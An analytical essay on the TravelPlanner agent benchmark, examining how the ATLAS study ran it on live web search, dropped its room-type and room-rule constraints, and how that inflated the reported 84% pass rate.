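# Dropping Benchmark Constraints When an Agent Moves from a Sandbox to Live Web Data

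## How TravelPlanner's sandbox scores a travel plan

A language agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps by calling a tool, such as a search function, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many agent benchmarks run in a sandbox, a closed, unchanging database with its own search tools. The agent works in the sandbox, and a script scores its answer against the database, which holds every fact the script needs. Live web search may not return all of those facts, so evaluators who move a sandbox benchmark onto it can drop the requirements that depend on the missing ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *ATLAS* when they ran a travel-planning benchmark on live web search and left out its requirements about rooms.

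*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips within the United States. The agent answers each with a day-by-day itinerary naming transport, meals, attractions and lodging. One request is for a week in three Colorado cities for five people leaving from Indianapolis with a budget of $15,100. They are bringing pets, want entire rooms, and hope to eat Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

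Each of these wishes is a constraint, a requirement that the plan must meet to pass. Most constraints depend on an attribute, a recorded property of an option. A script can check the wish about pets only because every listing in the database has a house-rules field that the script can search for "No pets".

### The closed database

The agent has six search tools. One lists the cities in a state (312 records), and the other five return flights (3,827,361), driving distances (17,603), restaurants (9,552), attractions (5,303) and accommodation (5,064). Flights make up 99% of the nearly four million records.

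In the full version of the test, called two-stage mode, the agent gathers its own information, saves useful results to a notebook, and then writes the plan from the notebook, with a limit of 30 steps. In an easier version, called sole-planning mode, the agent receives the relevant records at the start and only has to plan.

Xie and colleagues closed the database to keep evaluations "consistent and unbiased". Flights sell out and prices change, so two agents tested a week apart on live data would face different problems, and some of the gap between their scores would come from the data. In the sandbox, every agent sees the same records, and all the flights are from March 2022. Some early agents failed because they kept searching for flights in 2023 and got no results.

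Because its database is closed, TravelPlanner can also guarantee that every query has a solution. Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for each query, and a plan counted only if it passed the scoring script. TravelPlanner then reset each budget based on the cost of the human plan, since a loose budget would have let too many plans pass. An agent that fails a query has therefore missed a solution that exists, though this guarantee holds only for TravelPlanner's own database.

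### Thirteen constraints and three levels

TravelPlanner's scoring script checks each plan against eight unstated commonsense constraints and the hard constraints in the traveller's request. There are five kinds of hard constraint, and each request includes between one and four of them.

| Constraint | Kind | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Commonsense | Use only items that exist in the database; anything else counts as a hallucination |
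| Complete information | Commonsense | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging |
| Within current city | Commonsense | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
| Reasonable city route | Commonsense | Move between cities in a sensible order |
| Diverse restaurants | Commonsense | Never repeat a restaurant |
| Diverse attractions | Commonsense | Never repeat an attraction |
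| Non-conflicting transportation | Commonsense | Avoid clashes such as driving one's own car and also flying |
| Minimum nights stay | Commonsense | Stay at least as many nights as the listing demands |
| Budget | Hard | Keep the total cost within the stated sum |
| Room rule | Hard | Choose lodging that allows what the traveller needs: parties, smoking, children under 10, pets or visitors |
| Room type | Hard | Match the request: entire room, private room, shared room, or anything but shared |
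| Cuisine | Hard | Include the cuisines the traveller named |
| Transportation | Hard | Respect "no flight" or "no self-driving" |

TravelPlanner also has environment constraints, which cover cases where the database has no flight between two cities or no attractions in one of them. It does not score these separately. An agent that meets such a gap tends to invent something or leave a blank, and the first two checks in the table catch both.

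Queries have three levels of difficulty. An easy query is for one traveller, and its only hard constraint is a budget. A medium query is for a group of two to eight and adds one constraint, drawn at random from cuisine, room type and room rule. A hard query adds three constraints from a pool that also includes transportation. At any level, a trip can last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities.

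Xie and colleagues split the queries into 45 for training, 180 for validation (used while developing a system) and 1,000 for the final test. The validation set has 60 queries at each difficulty level. Counting the budget, that makes 60 × 1 + 60 × 2 + 60 × 4 = 420 hard constraints. The paper doesn't make clear whether the three constraints of a hard query include the budget, which would reduce the total to 360. However, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original experiments, passed 15.2% of the hard constraints on the validation set. That matches 64 out of 420, and no whole number out of 360 rounds to 15.2%.

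### From checks to a score

The agent writes its plan as ordinary text, which a script cannot read reliably, so Xie and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo convert each plan into a structured record before the script ran. *TREK* (2026), which presents a newer travel benchmark, objects that this conversion can affect the score, since an error could make a sound plan fail. The objection is fair but limited, because the model only reformats the plan and the script still checks each constraint. Some later work avoids this step by having the agent write the structured record itself.

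The script's verdicts feed three rates. Let *P* be the set of plans under evaluation and *C<sub>p</sub>* the constraints of one kind, commonsense or hard, that apply to plan *p*. The micro pass rate is the number of constraints passed divided by the number that apply, over all plans:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate is the share of plans that pass every constraint of that kind:

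$$\text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

Both come in a commonsense and a hard version. The final pass rate, the figure people usually quote, is stricter still. *FBOS-RL* (2026) defines it over the full set of constraints that apply to a plan, commonsense and hard together:

$$\text{final} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes every } c \in C_p^{\text{all}}]}{|P|}$$

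An agent must also deliver a plan. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists a valid, delivered itinerary as the first condition for a final pass.

Suppose two people want to spend three days in Nashville, starting from St. Louis, for at most $900. They want an entire room, are bringing a dog, and will not fly. This is a hard query, with eight commonsense and four hard constraints. The agent's plan has them drive both ways ($50), eat five meals at five different restaurants ($300, at $30 a head per meal), visit three different attractions, and spend two nights in an entire flat ($420, at $210 a night). The flat has a two-night minimum stay, and every item is in the database under Nashville. The total is $770, which is within budget, but the flat's house rules include "No pets".

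The plan passes all eight commonsense checks and three of the four hard constraints (budget, room type and transportation), but it fails the room rule. Its commonsense micro and macro rates are both 100%, its hard micro rate is 75%, and its hard macro rate and final pass rate are both 0%. A plan that passes eleven of the twelve checks gets the same final score as one that passes none. Without the room rule check, this plan would pass.

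If a second plan, for an easy query, passes everything, the hard micro rate over both plans is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 80%. The hard macro rate and the final pass rate are each 50%.

A plan counts toward the final pass rate only if it passes every check, so small chances of failure add up. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete an easy query, which has nine checks, about 63% of the time, and a hard query, which has twelve, about 54% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the pattern still holds. In *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 passed 81.0% of the commonsense constraints and 75.4% of the hard constraints on the test set, but only 23.4% of its plans passed every commonsense constraint, and its final pass rate was 21.2%.

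The micro and macro rates also weight the queries differently, which can mislead. The validation set's 60 hard queries contain 240 of its 420 hard constraints, so they carry more than half the weight in the hard micro rate. The macro rate counts each plan once, regardless of difficulty. An agent that does well mainly on easy queries can therefore have a higher macro rate than micro rate. For example, *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists EvoAgent, in sole-planning mode, as passing 58.81% of the hard constraints, while 62.22% of its plans passed all of theirs.

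### Listings that exist nowhere

An appendix to the TravelPlanner paper explains where the records came from, which is important for anyone repeating the test on the real web.

TravelPlanner's sandbox mixes real and made-up data. The attractions come from Google's Places service and are listed in their true cities. The driving distances also come from Google, and the flight schedules come from a public dataset for 1 March to 1 April 2022. TravelPlanner made up the fares by multiplying each flight's distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5.

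For restaurants, Xie and colleagues took names and average costs from a public dataset of the restaurant site Zomato, then assigned each restaurant a random city and cuisine. For lodgings, they took names, room types, prices, minimum stays, review scores and maximum occupancy from a public set of Airbnb listings, then assigned each listing a random city and random house rules. They say these changes avoid contamination, the risk that a model's training data already included the test's data.

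The shuffling is visible in the names of the lodgings and restaurants. In the human-written plan for the Colorado trip, the family stays first at "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side" in Grand Junction, then at "Sunny Chelsea Studio" in Alamosa, where they have lunch at "Emperor's Lounge - The Taj Mahal Hotel". Later systems produce plans with the same mismatches. A sample plan in the conference slides for *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) has travellers visiting Detroit stay in the heart of Fort Greene, a Brooklyn neighbourhood. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, they get an apartment ten minutes from Manhattan.

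This does little harm to TravelPlanner as a test of planning. The database is internally consistent, and the agent and the script read the same records, so a plan that respects those records is correct. An agent that relied on its own knowledge of American geography over the search results might even score worse.

Nobody can check a TravelPlanner listing against the world, because the listings are placed in the wrong cities. One puts an Upper West Side flat in Grand Junction, for example, so there is no owner there to ask about pets. A listing's room type still describes a real Airbnb property, but TravelPlanner assigned its house rules at random because the benchmark needed something to test. The sandbox stores both as fields in the same record, which hides this difference. Only the requests carry over to the live web. The evaluator needs new lodgings, which come with whatever attributes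 a search returns.

### Scores since 2024

In the first results, GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of only 0.6% on the test set when it ran in two-stage mode with ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with tool calls. The other models in that mode passed no queries. Even with all the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo reached only 4.4%. A simple program that always took the cheapest option passed 52.4% of the hard constraints, far more than any of the models, but completed no query because it never satisfied all the commonsense constraints at once.

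General-purpose models have improved since then, but their scores are still low. Zhu and colleagues measured 11.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 21.2% for GPT-5. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score below 15% for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

The larger gains came from training small models on the task. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu and colleagues reached 56.9% on the test set with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 180 queries. Bui and colleagues reported 52.65% in a paper accepted at the 2026 ICML conference and called it state of the art, though the *Planner-R1* result was already higher. Wu and colleagues reached 62.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on about a thousand synthetic queries after a first round of fine-tuning. None of these runs used the strongest models of late 2026, so they are a poor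 guide to what those models would score.

Some systems have scored higher, but under easier or different conditions. A footnote in *Planner-R1* reports 93.9% for a system that passed the constraints to an external solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying formal rules. This is strong evidence that the sandbox's constraints can be expressed in formal logic, but weaker evidence of how well a language model can plan unaided. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6% on the validation set, but its set-up filtered out options that broke the budget or other constraints before the model chose. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* reports 91.67% in two-stage mode and 94.44% in sole-planning mode, also on the 180 validation queries rather than the test set.

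The choice of query set can affect a score as much as the method does. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro for both, ATLAS scored 44.4% on the validation queries and 35.0% on the test queries. Choi and colleagues reported 84% when ATLAS was later run on the live web.

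## How ATLAS moved TravelPlanner to live web search

Choi and colleagues at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin–Madison built ATLAS (Agent-based Travel planning with Live Adaptive Search) and presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They ran most of their experiments in TravelPlanner's sandbox. For the last one, they replaced the sandbox's database with live web search and left out the constraints about rooms.

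### Five agents and two baselines

Choi and colleagues treat a travel request as a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard form in computer science with three parts:

$$P = \langle X, D, C \rangle$$

*X* is the set of slots to fill, such as lunch on day 1. *D* holds the options available for each slot, and *C* is the set of constraints. A plan solves the problem if it fills every slot with one of its options and meets every constraint. Textbook problems provide *D*, but ATLAS has to build it by searching, so the planner can't use a good hotel that the search missed.

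Five agents share the work, each a language model with its own prompt:

- The search agent calls the search tools and records the options it finds in a notebook.
- The constraint manager reads the request and the notebook and writes a numbered list of constraints. Some come from the request (the budget), some from the options (a hotel's minimum stay) and some from common sense (the trip should end where it began).
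- The planner writes an itinerary.
- The checker compares the itinerary with the notebook and the list of constraints, and calls it valid, invalid or unsatisfiable. An invalid plan goes back to the planner with feedback. "Unsatisfiable" means that no plan can work with the options found so far.
- The search advisor then works out what information is missing and suggests new searches.

In one sandbox request, five people wanted to travel from Charlotte to Hilton Head for at most $7,000. The planner's first itinerary had them drive both ways. The checker marked this unsatisfiable because the notebook contained the drive to Hilton Head but not the drive back. The search advisor suggested looking for flights. Once the notebook included flights, the planner again had the group drive both ways, and the checker rejected the plan as invalid. The next plan had them drive there and fly home, which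 would have left their car in Hilton Head. The fourth plan used flights both ways, and the checker accepted it.

These loops account for much of ATLAS's lead in the sandbox. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the validation queries, ATLAS had a final pass rate of 31.1% when it ran three rounds of checking but no follow-up searches. Allowing up to five follow-up searches raised the rate to 44.4%.

Choi and colleagues compared ATLAS with two simpler systems on the live web. One was ReAct, which in their multi-turn experiments amounts to ATLAS without the loops. It searches, writes a plan and stops. The other was a monolithic agent, which does the whole job itself. The monolithic agent often skipped the search and answered from the model's existing knowledge.

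### From the database to Google Search

Choi and colleagues ran the experiment from 4 to 18 August 2025. They kept TravelPlanner's 180 validation queries but moved every trip into a one-month window starting then, so that travel sites would have bookings available.

The ATLAS paper mentions no change to the budgets. One trip in the paper, from Washington to Myrtle Beach, has a $1,400 budget both in the sandbox, with March 2022 dates, and in a live demonstration, with November 2025 dates. Xie and colleagues had set the budgets from sandbox prices, so the same sum could be generous or far too small at real prices, and nobody wrote new plans to show that a solution still existed.

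ATLAS replaced the sandbox's searches for flights, lodging, restaurants and attractions with tools that send the search agent's requests to Google Search, limited to certain travel sites. A language model then extracts data from the results into a table with fixed columns modelled on the sandbox's records.

| Search | Sites | Columns | Rule for missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Google's flight search, Expedia | Flight number, price, departure and arrival times, duration, date, both cities | No blanks, but an airline code can replace the flight number |
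| Lodging | Expedia, Airbnb, Booking.com | Name, price, maximum occupancy, rating, city | Occupancy and rating can be blank |
| Restaurants | Tripadvisor | Name, average cost, cuisines, rating, city | Rating can be blank, but the model must give a figure for the cost |
| Attractions | Tripadvisor | Name, address, phone, website, city | No blanks |

The model therefore estimates some of the "live" data. If a restaurant's page shows only dollar signs, the model has to turn them into a specific price, accounting for the city's cost of living. The estimate then counts toward the trip's total cost as if it were a real price.

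The live version probably still calculates driving costs with the sandbox's formula rather than using live data. In the live demonstration, a 693 km drive costs $34. In two of the paper's sandbox examples, 400 km costs $20 and 398 km costs $19. All three fit a rate of five cents per kilometre, rounded down to a whole dollar.

### Leaving out room type and room rule

A lodging record in the sandbox has eight fields: name, price, room type, house rules, minimum nights, maximum occupancy, review score and city. The live table has five of these, omitting room type, house rules and minimum nights.

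Choi and colleagues explain two of these omissions in an appendix. They list room type and room rule among "certain unrealistic constraints present in the original data" and say that such attributes "are not typically available through real-world search". They therefore removed both constraints from the information-gathering prompts and from the scoring, "to ensure a fair assessment under real-world conditions". They don't report how often a search failed to return either attribute, so the claim rests on their judgement.

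With the constraints removed from the scoring, a plan can't fail for booking a shared room when the traveller asked for an entire flat. Removing them from the prompts also affects the search. The extraction step has no column for room type, so the table omits it even when it is clearly listed on an Airbnb page. The planner then receives only each listing's name, price, occupancy limit, rating and city.

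The appendix does not mention dropping the minimum stay. Its list of constraints, which covers the benchmark as a whole, still includes that one.

Traces of the room constraints remained in the prompts. The description of the lodging tool includes a sample request for "accommodations in the form of private rooms". Choi and colleagues also reused the search advisor's sandbox prompt, changing only the list of tools. It still includes an instruction to assume that a listing allows anything it does not explicitly forbid. This works in the sandbox, where every listing has a house-rules field. The live-web table has no such field, so the instruction would make every listing acceptable for a traveller with a dog.

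The queries probably still mentioned rooms, since Choi and colleagues say they kept them and describe no edits other than to the dates. They don't say what the agents did with the room preferences. The one live example they print in full is a solo trip whose only hard constraint is a budget.

Readers can easily miss the exclusion because Choi and colleagues don't mention it when they describe the live experiment in the main text or give the 84% result in the abstract. The abstract is the same in the ICLR proceedings. On Google's research site, they report the best rival's sandbox score as 17.8% instead of 23.3%, but they give the same live figures and again omit the exclusion. Later researchers can avoid the issue by using the sandbox scores, as Bui and colleagues do when they compare HiMAP-Travel with ATLAS on the sandbox test queries.

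### A new check for invented facts

In the sandbox, a script can check a plan against a complete list of hotels, but the live web has no such list. The search results may also be wrong before planning starts, because a language model writes the table of options and can make up entries.

Google offers a search feature for its Gemini models in which the model writes and runs the queries, processes the results and composes an answer. Choi and colleagues don't say whether they used it, but their set-up has the same weak point. Their instructions to leave no field blank may even encourage a model to make up plausible entries.

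ATLAS therefore added the no-hallucination rate, the share of attempted plans in which every travel detail is true and comes from the search results. A second language model with its own search tool grades each finished plan by looking up every detail in it.

The main text calls this judge "independent", but the appendix says it uses the same base model as the agent. Because the judge runs its own search, it should still catch a hotel that doesn't exist, but it is less likely to catch a mistake the model tends to repeat, such as misreading a certain kind of price listing. The main text also says the judge checks factual accuracy, while the appendix says it checks whether each detail "exists on the web". A real hotel with the wrong price might pass the second test. Choi and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's.

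The verdicts probably affect the final pass rate too, since Choi and colleagues count hallucinated details as one category of commonsense failure in the live runs.

### Feedback after each plan

The live experiment also gave each system three attempts at every request. After each of the first two attempts, Choi and colleagues added the failed plan and feedback on which constraints it had violated to the original request, and the system tried again. They wanted to imitate a traveller who refines a plan in conversation with an assistant.

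Their printed example is a week-long trip from Kona, Hawaii, to three cities in California for at most $5,800. In ATLAS's first plan, the traveller flies to Los Angeles, drives to San Francisco and San Diego, and flies home. The feedback listed four problems:

- The plan used the same San Francisco restaurant twice.
- It mixed flights with driving.
- One breakfast was "invalid in the sandbox".
- The lodging in Los Angeles was hallucinated.

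The constraint manager turned these complaints into new constraints, including some that banned the rejected restaurant and lodging by name. The search advisor suggested looking for flights between the California cities. The second plan used flights throughout, replaced the lodging, and did not repeat any restaurants.

The experiment had no sandbox, so the phrase "invalid in the sandbox" suggests that Choi and colleagues reused TravelPlanner's scoring script and gave it the recorded search results in place of the database.

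This feedback is more informative than what most travellers could offer. A traveller might complain about eating at the same place twice, but would have to look up a hotel to discover that it doesn't exist. The feedback also reveals rules that an agent could not reasonably guess. Choi and colleagues say that the bans on repeating a restaurant and on combining flights with driving may not match real-world practice. When they gave ATLAS those two rules in advance in the sandbox, its final pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%. So some of the improvement between live attempts must come from learning the rules.

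### Live results

All figures below are percentages.

| Method | Plan | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | No hallucination | Final pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic agent | First | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 3.9 |
| Monolithic agent | Second | 18.3 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 62.2 | 17.2 |
| Monolithic agent | Third | 31.1 | 29.8 | 27.8 | 65.6 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | First | 21.7 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 76.2 | 21.1 |
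| ReAct | Second | 52.2 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 74.4 | 51.7 |
| ReAct | Third | 58.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 58.9 |
| ATLAS | First | 26.1 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 26.1 |
| ATLAS | Second | 70.0 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 69.4 |
| ATLAS | Third | 83.9 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 83.9 |

The 84% in the abstract is ATLAS's score on its third attempt, when 151 of its 180 plans passed. On the first attempt, 47 passed.

ReAct's final pass rate nearly tripled over the three attempts and the monolithic agent's rose sevenfold, so Choi and colleagues are unfair to both when they write that the two systems "stagnate" at 58.9% and 27.2%. ReAct did stagnate on hallucinations. Its no-hallucination rate stayed around 76%, while ATLAS's climbed to 92%. The paper gives ReAct's first figure as 76.22%, which is not a possible share of 180 plans and is probably a misprint for 76.11%. In the failure analysis, all three systems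 soon stopped repeating restaurants once they knew the rule, since the web offers plenty of others, but ReAct kept inventing details even after Choi and colleagues had pointed them out.

The remaining hard constraints had almost no effect on which plans passed. Over their three attempts, ATLAS and ReAct together produced 563 plans that met every commonsense constraint, and only three of those failed a hard constraint. Many other plans failed hard constraints, but they had already failed commonsense ones. The two kinds of failure overlap partly because the benchmark can't assess hard constraints properly when details are missing or hallucinated.

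On the first attempt, ATLAS scored 26.1% and ReAct 21.1%, a difference of nine plans. Chance could explain this gap, since its standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points if the two sets of results were independent. On the third attempt ATLAS led by 25 points, which chance could not plausibly explain.

In the sandbox, ATLAS had led ReAct by 24 points without any feedback. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on the live web to its larger number of options. They describe the sandbox as sparse, with "a single, hidden solution" that an agent must search and check repeatedly to find, and say the live web has "abundant options", so a simple search is often enough. This explanation is plausible up to a point, since TravelPlanner's tightened budgets make solutions rarer.

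ReAct barely did better on the live web than in the sandbox, though, scoring 21.1% against 20.6% even with fewer constraints. If plentiful options were the main reason, it should have improved more. The gap narrowed because ATLAS fell from 44.4% to 26.1%. The live runs allowed five follow-up searches instead of ten, but that doesn't explain the drop, since ATLAS also scored 44.4% in the sandbox with a limit of five.

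Invented search results are a more likely cause. ATLAS's checker compares a plan with the options in the notebook, so it can't detect an option that the search agent made up. On the first attempt, the judge found hallucinations in about 24% of plans from both ATLAS and ReAct. If hallucinations were equally common in good and bad plans, they would have reduced ATLAS's 44% to about 34%, which leaves part of the drop unexplained.

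## How much of the test the live version removed

The live version dropped 141 of the 420 hard constraints and changed the scoring of 98 of the 180 queries. Choi and colleagues name the two constraints they left out, but they don't report these totals or how often each constraint appears in the queries. The totals and the breakdowns that follow are calculated from the paper's published counts and percentages.

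### Counting the missing constraints

The counts come from a different experiment in the ATLAS paper. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) turned TravelPlanner into a conversation. It held back one or two of the traveller's constraints, let the agent write a plan, and then introduced the missing constraints to test whether the agent could adapt. It used 120 validation queries, each for a group of two to eight people with at least one constraint besides the budget. The validation set has exactly 120 such queries, the 60 medium and 60 hard ones.

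Choi and colleagues followed this set-up in the sandbox and report running 77 cases with a late constraint on room rules, 64 on room types and 48 on cuisines. The medium and hard queries have 60 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 240 constraints besides their budgets, so the other 51 must concern transportation. Room rules and room types account for 141 of the 420 constraints in total, which leaves 279.

The live results confirm this total. A micro pass rate is one whole number divided by another, so each total allows only certain percentages. All nine live micro rates for hard constraints fit a total of 279. For example, ATLAS's 86.38% on its third attempt is 241/279, and the monolithic agent's 10.04% on its first is 28/279. A random percentage with two decimal places has about a 1 in 36 chance of fitting, so nine fits are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

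The rates don't fit the other plausible totals. A total of 420 would mean that no constraints were missing, and 343 or 356 would mean that only one of the two was. The rates also show that a hard query's three constraints don't include its budget. If they did, 219 constraints would remain, and the rates don't fit that total either.

The live version therefore removed one third of the hard constraints. Every query kept its budget, so the whole loss fell on the 240 other hard constraints, 59% of which were removed. Of all 1,860 checks, including the commonsense ones, only 7.6% were lost. That figure understates the change because most of the 1,860 checks are the same eight rules applied to every plan, while the constraints that distinguish one traveller's request from another's are mostly in the 240.

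### Where the loss fell

Easy queries were unaffected because their only hard constraint is a budget. Every hard query lost at least one room constraint, because each has three of the four possible extra constraints (room rule, room type, cuisine and transportation), and two of those four are about rooms.

The 60 hard queries can account for at most 120 of the 141 missing constraints. The other 21 or more must come from medium queries, which have only one each to lose. The number of queries that lost at least one constraint must therefore be between 81 and 120.

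The conversation experiment narrows this range to a single number. In its 48 cuisine cases, ReAct passed 70.95% of the hard constraints and ATLAS passed 85.81%. A medium query has two hard constraints and a hard query has four, so the 48 queries have an even number of constraints between 96 and 192. Only 148 fits both percentages, which means 22 of the queries are medium and 26 are hard. The same method gives 20 medium and 57 hard queries with a room rule, and 18 medium and 46 hard with a room type. The three medium counts add up to 60, as they should.

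| Level | Queries | Hard constraints in the sandbox | Room rules removed | Room types removed | Hard constraints left | Queries affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Medium | 60 | 120 | 20 | 18 | 82 | 38 |
| Hard | 60 | 240 | 57 | 46 | 137 | 60 |
| All | 180 | 420 | 77 | 64 | 279 | 98 |

Of the 60 hard queries, 43 lost two constraints and 17 lost one. A request like the Colorado trip, which specifies pets, entire rooms and four cuisines, would keep only the budget and cuisine constraints.

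The live version removed somewhat more of the test than TravelPlanner's design would suggest. Xie and colleagues say they chose each hard query's constraints at random. An even draw would leave each of the four kinds of constraint out of about 15 of the 60 hard queries, but cuisine is missing from 34 and room rule from only 3. As a result, 43 hard queries have both room constraints, where an even draw would give about 30.

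The exclusion also made the three difficulty levels more alike. Easy queries still had an average of one hard constraint, but the average fell from 2 to 1.4 for medium queries and from 4 to 2.3 for hard ones. The number of queries with a budget as their only hard constraint rose from 60 to 98, more than half the set. Budgets rose from 43% to 65% of all hard constraints, so the live "hard constraint" score mostly measures whether the agent stayed within budget.

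### Checks that stayed on weak data

The 279 remaining hard constraints are 180 budgets, 51 transportation rules and 48 cuisine requests. A script can check the transportation rules without outside data by looking for a flight or a car in the plan. Checking the other 228 constraints depends on what the live search recorded.

Budgets are the weaker of the two, because the model had to choose a price for any restaurant that didn't list one. The live demonstration for Myrtle Beach shows ten restaurants with average costs between $30 and $75, and nine of the ten figures are multiples of five. The round numbers are consistent with estimates, although some restaurants may have published them.

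Errors of this kind grow with the size of the group. If five people each eat fifteen restaurant meals in a week and the estimates are $10 too low per person per meal, the recorded total is $750 too low, about 5% of the $15,100 budget for the Colorado trip. A plan the travellers can't afford could then pass, while estimates that are too high could cause a sound plan to fail.

Lodging costs have a similar problem. In the extraction prompt, all prices are per person per night, but booking sites usually quote a price for the whole room or property. Maximum occupancy is also an optional field. A group that doesn't fit into one room has to pay for another, so the cost of the stay is uncertain without the occupancy. This affects only the 120 medium and hard queries, since the easy ones are for solo travellers.

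The minimum stay, a commonsense constraint, seems to have remained in the score without any recorded data to check it against. All nine live commonsense micro rates fit a total of 1,440 checks, or eight for each of the 180 plans. For instance, ATLAS's final 96.81% is 1,394/1,440, while the nearest possible rates with seven checks per plan would be 96.75% and 96.83%. The simplest reading is that all eight of TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints still counted, including the minimum stay. But the live lodging table has no column for minimum nights, and Choi and colleagues don't say how they judged the constraint without one.

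The live table left out each listing's minimum stay, which matters because that requirement separated good agents from bad ones in the sandbox. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, even when given all the relevant records, met it in only 29% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty level. In the ATLAS experiments, checking and follow-up searches that relied on each listing's minimum stay cut violations from 33 to 4.

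### Why so few plans failed a hard constraint

Few live plans failed only because of the remaining hard constraints. ATLAS's final pass rate equals its commonsense macro rate on its first and third attempts, and only 3 of the 563 ATLAS and ReAct plans that met every commonsense constraint failed a hard one.

Plans that met every commonsense constraint failed a hard one far more often in the sandbox. On the 1,000 test queries, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55 of 405 such plans from ATLAS failed a hard constraint (14%), as did 65 of 260 from ReAct (25%). Feedback can't explain the whole difference, because only 1 of 86 such plans failed on the first live attempt, before the agents had received any feedback.

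Live plans that failed one hard constraint seem to have failed nearly all of them, so the cause was apparently not overspending or booking the wrong kind of restaurant. Across the live runs of all three systems, 780 plans failed at least one hard constraint, and together they failed 1,198 constraints. That is 1.54 per failed plan, and the average live query had 1.55. In the sandbox, by contrast, ATLAS's failed plans missed an average of 1.6 hard constraints on validation queries that averaged 2.3.

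The likely explanation is that the benchmark has trouble with missing or hallucinated details, which Choi and colleagues list as a separate failure category, "Eval unqualified". An invented hotel would then make a plan fail its budget, cuisine and transportation checks together. If so, the live hard-constraint rates mostly measure whether a plan was complete and its details were real, which the commonsense constraints already cover.

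Excluding constraints may be one reason the complete, real plans almost never failed a hard constraint, and the sandbox results by difficulty level support this. On easy queries, where the budget is the only hard constraint, ATLAS and ReAct together produced 48 plans that met every commonsense constraint, and only one exceeded its budget. On hard queries, they produced 60 such plans, and 14 failed a hard constraint. The live version removed the room constraints, which made many of its queries resemble the easy ones.

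Removing the room constraints also makes the budget easier to meet. If a traveller needs an entire flat that accepts dogs, a planner that ignores both requirements can still book the cheapest shared room. Oh and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in the sandbox with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When they added a room or cuisine constraint to a finished plan, the revised plan often went over a budget that the original had met. Revisions less often brought an over-budget plan within budget.

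The room checks, however, had little direct effect on ATLAS's sandbox score. On the validation queries, only seven of its plans met every commonsense constraint but failed a hard one. Rescoring the plans without the room checks could have added at most seven passes, or 3.9 percentage points. This understates the full effect of excluding the room constraints, because ATLAS generated the plans under those constraints and might have produced better ones without them.

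Excluding constraints probably explains only part of the result, since every hard query still had two or three hard constraints. The live web's many options would also make budget and cuisine constraints easier to satisfy, and the unchanged budgets may have been generous at the prices the search recorded.

The live search tools gave the planner further help. Their prompts instructed the model to prioritise the cheapest flights and lodging, and to try to find at least four restaurants for each cuisine the traveller had requested. The sandbox's lodging and restaurant tools accept only a city name and return whatever the database holds for that city. A live planner therefore started from a list that already suited the budget and the cuisine request.

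The published results can't separate these causes. Choi and colleagues could measure the effect of exclusion by running ATLAS in the sandbox with the room fields hidden and the room checks switched off, but they report no such run.

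## What makes a constraint impossible to check

Choi and colleagues dropped the two room constraints, calling them unrealistic. That could mean that no traveller wants such a thing, that nobody records the attribute, that the search tool doesn't return it, or that the rule is only a convention of the benchmark. The remedy depends on which of these is true. An evaluator can drop a constraint that no traveller cares about, but if the search tool doesn't return a fact that travellers do care about, a better tool may be enough.

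### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

Travellers do care about room types and house rules. Pets are among the ten most popular search filters worldwide, according to Vrbo's *What are House Rules*, a help page for owners of holiday rentals. Airbnb has a search filter for the type of place, and its *How to select the type of space guests will have* (2025) explains to hosts that guests want to know if they'll be sharing the space. But Airbnb now offers hosts the shared-room option only for hostels, so a TravelPlanner query that asks for a shared room may find few matches there.

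TravelPlanner's house rules are the clearest example of an attribute that nobody records, because they were assigned at random and no owner chose them. On the live web, real owners set the rules, but they may not have considered everything a traveler might want. For example, whether a guest's friend can visit for an afternoon may not be recorded anywhere until someone asks.

The room constraints in the live experiment fit the third meaning best, because ATLAS's live table left out both attributes even if the listing page displayed them.

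By convention, the benchmark bans mixing flights with driving, and Choi and colleagues kept the ban in the live version despite their doubts about it. On their example trip from Hawaii to California, the traveller has to fly to the mainland, so the ban rules out a hire car for the whole week.

The live prompts still contain a second convention, an instruction that "Washington" refers to "the one in Seattle, WA" and not to Washington, D.C. In the live demonstration, however, the drive from Washington to Myrtle Beach is 693 km, which fits the capital but not Seattle, on the other side of the continent.

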